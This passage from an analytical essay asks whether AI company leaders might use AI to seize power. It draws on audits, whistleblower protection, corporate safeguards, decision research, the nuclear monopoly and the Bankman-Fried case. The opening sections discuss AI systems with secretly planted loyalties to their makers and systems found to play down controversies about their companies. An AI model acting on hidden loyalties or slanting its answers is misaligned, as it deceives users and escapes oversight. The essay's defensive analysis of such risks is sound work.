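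Audits will also raise false alarms. Suppose that one system in 100 has a planted loyalty, and an audit flags 80% of those but also 20% of the others, because they favour their bosses unprompted. Only about 4% of the flagged systems would have a planted loyalty. A flag is a reason to investigate how a system came to behave as it does, but weak evidence against any particular person. Forethought wants independent auditors to have thorough access to models and their training records, partly because a planted loyalty may be easier to find in the records than in the system's answers.

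Whistleblowers can report what audits miss. Forethought recommends secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation as a failsafe. But the law may protect an employee only if she reports something illegal, and planting a secret loyalty in an AI system may not be illegal. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* proposes making it unlawful for a company to lie about whether it complies with its own safety framework. If a company promised in its framework to audit for secret loyalties, skipped the audits and claimed to have done them, an employee could report a clear violation. The proposal would not cover safeguards that the company never promised.

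As AI replaces engineers, fewer employees will be left to notice covert preparations for a coup. Forethought therefore suggests that AI systems should alert several independent people if someone asks them for help with one.

### Safeguards in 2026

By 2026 the leading AI companies had published rules against some kinds of hidden agenda. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, quote OpenAI's rule that its assistant must never steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and Anthropic's rule that Claude should not privilege the company's interests when deciding how to help. They also found that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that created them. So a published rule doesn't guarantee how a system behaves, and a leader with enough control over the system's training could override the rule.

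Anthropic took some steps to guard against its own insiders. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* aims to prevent sabotage or manipulation of its models, and dangerous use of them "within Anthropic itself". Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that the company's 2026 safety policy requires security against insiders and recommends that the industry extend this protection up to and including the chief executive. In October 2026, almost three months ahead of its target date, Anthropic also marked as complete its goal of building a world-class internal red team to attack its safeguards and find weaknesses.

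These measures could catch a leader who tampered with a model, but they have broader purposes. In describing its compliance framework for California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, Anthropic names the risks of cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control over those systems, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It doesn't name a seizure of power by a company's own leaders. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* expresses doubt that the leading companies have the necessary monitoring in place. The external auditors that six companies agreed with the White House to hire could help if their work came to include testing for loyalty to executives.

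Governments have good reason to look for AI systems that secretly favour a company. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* lists the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency among the bodies that could test for this. But every institution now able to evaluate frontier models belongs to the executive branch, which doesn't have the same incentive to look for loyalty to itself, and no independent third party looks for it. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that governments buy AI from several companies and get their testing tools from sources independent of the systems being tested. That would protect a government from a disloyal supplier, but a president could still control the officials who run the tests. If that control reduced his chance of discovery to zero, the option in the example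 would be worth 18 to him instead of 12.

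## How leaders have decided in practice

Every calculation so far has assumed that the leader compares average outcomes, at least roughly. Research suggests that many executives don't, and some people would refuse to seize power whatever the averages were.

### Good enough, and affordable

The economist Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* questioned traditional theory's "economic man", who knows nearly everything relevant, has stable preferences and can work out which option is best. Simon described someone who instead sets an *aspiration level*, the least that would satisfy him, and takes the first option that reaches it. A man selling his house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer of at least that much, without estimating the chance of a better one. Simon later called this satisficing, and Bostrom lists it among the things that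 may hold a human organisation back from seizing power.

A leader who has 100 units and would be satisfied with 90 never uses the formula for p*, because he isn't looking for anything better. If he wanted 150, he would start looking, but he might still reject a coup. In the strictest version of Simon's rule, every possible result of an option has to be satisfactory, so a coup with a 99% chance of success is unacceptable if failure means prison. Simon expected aspiration levels to rise when people easily find good options, so this restraint may not last. A chief executive whose company keeps doubling in value may come to think 100 units is too little.

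*Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, a 1987 paper by James March and Zur Shapira, compared decision theory with how executives describe risk. They drew mainly on Shapira's interviews with 50 American and Israeli executives and on a study of 509 Canadian and American ones by Kenneth MacCrimmon and Donald Wehrung. March and Shapira concluded that managers are quite insensitive to probability estimates and pay more attention to whether they will meet critical targets. About 80% of the executives Shapira interviewed counted only bad outcomes as risk, and the size of a possible loss mattered more to them than its likelihood. The executives also distinguished sharply between gambling and taking risks, which they thought a skilled manager could control.

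Shapira's *Risk Taking* reports a survey of 700 managers. It found that they imagined scenarios instead of estimating probabilities, and that the need to stay in control and avoid especially dangerous results strongly influenced them. Someone who thinks this way may reject a coup because it could end in prison, whether his chance of success is 4% or 40%. He may also go ahead at 4% if he believes he can manage the danger.

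The danger of ruin also seems to restrain many people who are losing. In *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, researchers asked 224 managers from the United States, Canada and Europe to choose between returns that all fell short of a target. When no loss would be ruinous, 71% sought risk. When the researchers introduced ruinous losses for 75 of the managers, 64% of that group switched to avoiding risk. A failed coup is about as ruinous as a loss can be, so this is some evidence that most cornered executives wouldn't attempt one. But the other 27 managers didn't switch (some may have been cautious already), and all the choices were hypothetical.

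Company founders often limit their losses too. The management researcher Saras Sarasvathy gave 27 expert entrepreneurs, whose companies ranged in size from $200 million to $6.5 billion, the same imaginary product and asked them to think aloud for about two hours while they built a business around it. In work published from 2001, she reported that most started from the people and money they already had and asked what they could afford to lose, rather than starting with an estimate of the return. In a later comparison, 37 business students given the same problems relied more on forecasts.

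A leader who refuses to risk more than 20 units will reject a coup that puts 100 at risk, however large the prize. But the same rule could let him prepare for one. The secret preparation in the previous section used up only 2 units, and he might count that as his whole loss and overlook the 5% chance of discovery. Sarasvathy studied only people who had succeeded, so her results don't show how founders in general decide.

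The formula is still relevant, because a leader who has never estimated a probability could ask an AI adviser for an estimate and might give it more weight than he gave his own guesses.

### Refusing before calculating

Many people would reject a coup as wrong without calculating its expected value. The best-known philosophical defence of this attitude comes from Robert Nozick, who argued in 1974 that other people's rights are *side constraints* on what a person may do, not goods to add up. On his view, each person has only one life, and someone who sacrifices it for the benefit of others uses that person as a resource. A usurper takes away millions of people's say in how they live, and the happiness of future generations doesn't compensate them for that.

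Critics find it odd that such constraints forbid a seizure of power that would prevent five others, if seizures of power are so bad. Most people also think constraints give way when the stakes are high enough. The legal philosopher Michael Moore defends a *threshold* view, on which a person may not torture an innocent to save two lives but may do so to prevent a great enough catastrophe. If the threshold is a million lives, a one-in-a-trillion chance of securing Bostrom's 10^58 future lives far exceeds it, with an expected value of 10^46 lives. On this reasoning, astronomical stakes override nearly any constraint that isn't absolute.

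A defender of constraints can answer that thresholds apply to averting disasters, not to improving an already good future, and that other people might settle space without a coup. This won't persuade a leader who sincerely expects a disaster unless he takes over. The more relevant argument for him is that he should distrust any calculation that favors seizing power.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2008 that sincerely believing one ought to rule is poor evidence that it is true, because humans evolved in groups where people who took power "for the good of the tribe" tended to benefit from it themselves. Suppose that seizing power would be for the best in one situation in 1,000. A leader would correctly favour it in 90% of those situations, but out of vanity or fear he would also favour it in 5% of the others. When he concludes that he should seize power, the chance that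 he is right is only about 2%. He should act only if a justified seizure would do at least about 55 times as much good as an unjustified one would do harm.

Even a utilitarian can accept this reply. MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that naive calculations in favour of doing harm for the sake of good consequences are almost never correct in practice. But a rule against ever trusting them would also have ruled out the German officers' attempt to kill Hitler and take over the government in July 1944. A would-be dictator can always compare himself to those officers, even though they were trying to remove a dictator.

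### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Several prominent people wanted the country to exploit this monopoly before it ended. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that if Americans were ruthlessly realistic, they would destroy the capacity of any country that was not a firm ally to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. He thought it would probably give in, but he would accept a war because he expected a later one, with bombs on both sides, to be worse. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in London that the West should threaten to raze Soviet cities unless the Soviets left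 Berlin and eastern Germany. The mathematician John von Neumann was still arguing for an immediate attack in about 1950, according to his obituary in *Life* magazine.

President Truman did not start a preventive war while only the United States had atomic bombs. In June 1946 his government proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous atomic facilities and the United States would eventually give up its bombs. The Soviet Union rejected it. When the Soviets blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Truman supplied the city by air. He also sent B-29 bombers to Britain as an implied threat, although those aircraft were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. In April 1950, NSC-68, a secret American strategy paper, advised against preventive war.

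Doubt about success may be enough to explain this restraint. The United States had about nine atomic bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. Even if the United States won, it would have needed a huge army to occupy the Soviet Union, and it had cut its forces from about 12 million to 1.5 million.

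The United States also seemed to have little to lose by waiting. It was already the richest and strongest country, and in July 1948 the CIA thought the Soviets would most probably get the bomb in mid-1953. On the scale of the running example, S might have been 800 instead of 100, which would have raised the threshold to 80%. Harmon's committee gave no assurance of success close to that. A country that already had so much could refuse such a war without being unusually averse to risk.

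Morality seems to have mattered as well. In July 1948 Truman told advisers that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon because it killed women and children, and he refused to transfer custody of it to the armed forces. NSC-68 predicted that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. But Truman had allowed the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and in September 1948 he told his defence secretary that he would use the bomb again if he had to. He therefore had no absolute rule against using it, though he may have had one against starting a war.

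A better test would be a government that had good odds and still refused. By 1953 the American stockpile had passed 1,000 bombs, and in 1954 Eisenhower's government considered preventive war and formally rejected it. But by then the Soviets could retaliate, so failure would have been more damaging even though success had become more likely. The comparison therefore can't show whether the government refused for moral reasons or because of the risk.

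Truman's decision not to fight a preventive war against the Soviet Union while only the United States had nuclear weapons is reassuring about states, but less so about a single leader with obedient AI. Truman would have needed Congress, allies and thousands of airmen to fight that war, and the gains wouldn't have belonged to him personally.

### Sam Bankman-Fried

In January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges (Cowen 2022, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*). Cowen asked whether a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, and Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that the answer was yes. Cowen then offered him the 51% double-or-nothing game described earlier, with the Earth as the stake and the option to keep playing.

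Bankman-Fried first cautioned that a second Earth might add less than it seemed to, because people from the first might eventually have colonised it anyway. The same correction raises S when other people could settle the stars. He also asked how anyone could know the offer was real. But he went along with the pure hypothetical, and when Cowen suggested that repeated play would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

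He seems to have taken the same attitude to business. Caroline Ellison, his former girlfriend, who ran his trading firm Alameda Research, testified that he called himself "truly risk neutral" (Guzman 2024, *Inside the Courtroom Where SBF Was Sentenced to 25 Years*). According to White, in *The FTX trial, day five*, he asked Ellison in 2021 what would happen if Alameda made another $3 billion of venture investments. She told him that Alameda would find it almost impossible to repay its loans if lenders recalled them all at once, but he made the investments anyway. She believed that such a recall would force Alameda to use FTX customers' money.

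When cryptocurrency prices fell in 2022, lenders wanted their money back, and Alameda used FTX customers' deposits to pay them. FTX collapsed that November. The judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. Ellison also testified that Bankman-Fried thought rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no place in his utilitarianism, so on her account no prohibition would have stopped him before he calculated the consequences (Weiss, 2023, *Caroline Ellison’s latest testimony included utilitarianism, Saudi money, Thai prostitutes*).

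A jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Kaplan said that Bankman-Fried had weighed the consequences of getting caught, discounted by their probability, against the gain from getting away with it. DW's *Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years over FTX fraud* quotes Kaplan as saying that he had made "a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught". Kaplan also cited Ellison's testimony that Bankman-Fried would happily flip a coin if one side would destroy the world and the other would make it twice as good.

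Bankman-Fried's lawyer argued that his client decided "with math in his head" rather than malice in his heart. The prosecutor found this troubling because it meant that Bankman-Fried would commit the crime again if he thought the mathematics justified it (White, *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried*). Judge Kaplan largely agreed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fallen crypto mogul Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years in prison* (2024) quotes him as saying that he meant the sentence partly to disable Bankman-Fried for a long time. Prison restrains such a person regardless of how likely he thinks he is to be caught, which the threat of punishment cannot do. Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026.

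One case is enough to show that a powerful person has reasoned this way in practice, but it can't show how common this is, because leaders who reason the same way and decide to obey the law don't end up in court. The evidence is also open to doubt, since Ellison had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors, and Bankman-Fried denied that he had meant to steal. Futurism reports that after the collapse he described his "ethics stuff" as "mostly a front". If that was true, he may have wanted power and money first and found the utilitarian argument afterwards.

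Kaplan remarked that expected value could just as easily be called cost-benefit analysis, according to Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024), and plenty of law-abiding companies use that. Bankman-Fried stood out because he combined it with indifference to risk, a rejection of ordinary moral rules and access to other people's money. Even as a utilitarian calculation, his bet looks careless, since the customers' losses should have counted as much as his own. Unlike someone staging a coup, he could slide into fraud one transfer at a time, and he didn't have to hurt anyone he could see.

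### What heads of AI companies have said and done

*The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* (Pillay, 2025) quotes Hassabis as saying that the people leading AI have a huge amount of responsibility, "probably too much". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that the best way to keep AI under control was to distribute it fairly equally. Amodei said that building too fast risked losing control of AI, while building too slowly could let authoritarian countries win. None of these public statements describes a plan to seize power. The views may be sincere, but they also suited the speakers. Meta was giving its models away at the time, and Amodei's fear of authoritarian countries is a reason for his company to keep building.

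In June 2025 Musk said he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised it was happening with or without him, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He added that even if AI turned out badly for humanity, he would at least like to be alive to see it. If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race*, written by opponents of building superintelligence, quotes these remarks alongside Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. They suspect that many executives who give such numbers don't really feel what the numbers mean. If so, the executives resemble March and Shapira's managers more than Bankman-Fried.

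Statements like these should barely change an observer's mind. A leader who wanted to rule the world would have good reason to say that nobody should, and a harmless one might talk grandly to impress investors. The table, whose figures are all invented, starts with an observer who sees a 5% chance that a leader would seize power if he could.

| What the observer learns | Chance if he is harmless | Chance if he is dangerous | New suspicion |
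|---|---|---|---|
| He says nobody should have sole control | 95% | 90% | 4.7% |
| He talks about remaking the world | 20% | 25% | 6.2% |
| He accepts a board that can really remove him | 40% | 10% | 1.3% |
| He refuses such a board | 60% | 90% | 7.3% |

Leaders' governance choices are better evidence than their speeches, but only if the limits they accept are real. In June 2023, Sam Altman said it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him. The board fired him that November. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was returning and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. The episode shows that a board's legal right to dismiss a leader may do little to constrain him if the staff take his side. It doesn't show that Altman wanted unchecked power, since many employees had their own reasons to want him back.

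OpenAI later planned to end its nonprofit parent's control of the business, then abandoned that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 it completed a restructuring that let the nonprofit keep the power to appoint the board but removed the cap on investors' profits.

Anthropic's founders gave a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, the power to choose a majority of its board, although a large enough majority of shareholders can change this arrangement. Zuckerberg has kept majority voting control of Meta through a special class of shares. Founders often want such control for ordinary reasons, such as resisting pressure for quick profits. Musk's xAI began as a benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to consider the public good, but gave up that status in 2024. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google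 for a more independent legal structure, partly so that no single company would control very powerful AI. Google turned them down in 2021. Their request is hard to interpret because it would have limited Google's power and might have increased the founders' own.

Restraint that required leaders to give something up would be stronger evidence, but there are few examples involving personal power. In 2022 Anthropic had a version of Claude ready but held it back for safety reasons, so OpenAI's ChatGPT reached the public first. The delay may have lost the company an early lead, but it did not reduce Amodei's control of the company. In 2025 Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who had voted to dismiss Altman, said that AI teams had repeatedly cut corners to launch before a competitor. That suggests their leaders find it hard to give up even a few weeks' advantage, but competition explains this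 as well as ambition does.

### Whether ambition selects unusual people

Studies of ordinary people will be a poor guide to leaders if leaders differ from everyone else. MacCrimmon and Wehrung's *Characteristics of Risk Taking Executives* used 13 measures of risk-taking to compare more than 500 top business executives. They found that the most successful executives took the most risks, while the more mature ones were the most cautious. This doesn't establish that taking risks causes success, because success may make it easier to take risks, and people whose gambles failed were probably missing from the sample.

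In 2018 Moritz Heß and colleagues reported that members of Germany's federal and state parliaments described themselves as more willing to take risks than the general population did. In the same year, Lior Sheffer and colleagues published experiments with serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians' willingness to take risks depended strongly on whether the researchers described a policy in terms of gains or losses, and they were more inclined than other citizens to persist with a failing course of action. These experiments are some evidence that prospect theory applies to more than students gambling for small sums.

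People who want power can also have self-control. In 1982 David McClelland and Richard Boyatzis followed up 237 managers at AT&T who had written short stories about pictures early in their careers. Among managers in non-technical jobs, those whose stories showed a strong interest in influence, little need to be liked and a good deal of restraint had generally risen further after 16 years. This is encouraging if restraint makes such people respect rules, but less so if it helps them prepare in secret to seize power.

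Even a modest selection effect could matter. Suppose that 1% of people would seize power if they had a good chance, and that such people are ten times as likely as others to reach the top of an AI company. They would then make up about 9% of those leaders. Among ten leaders chosen independently, the chance of at least one such person would be 62%, compared with 10% if leaders were like everyone else. Nobody has measured the 1% or the factor of ten, and selection could also work in the other direction, since boards and voters reject many people who seem reckless or domineering. But founders largely avoid this screening because they don't need anyone to promote them.
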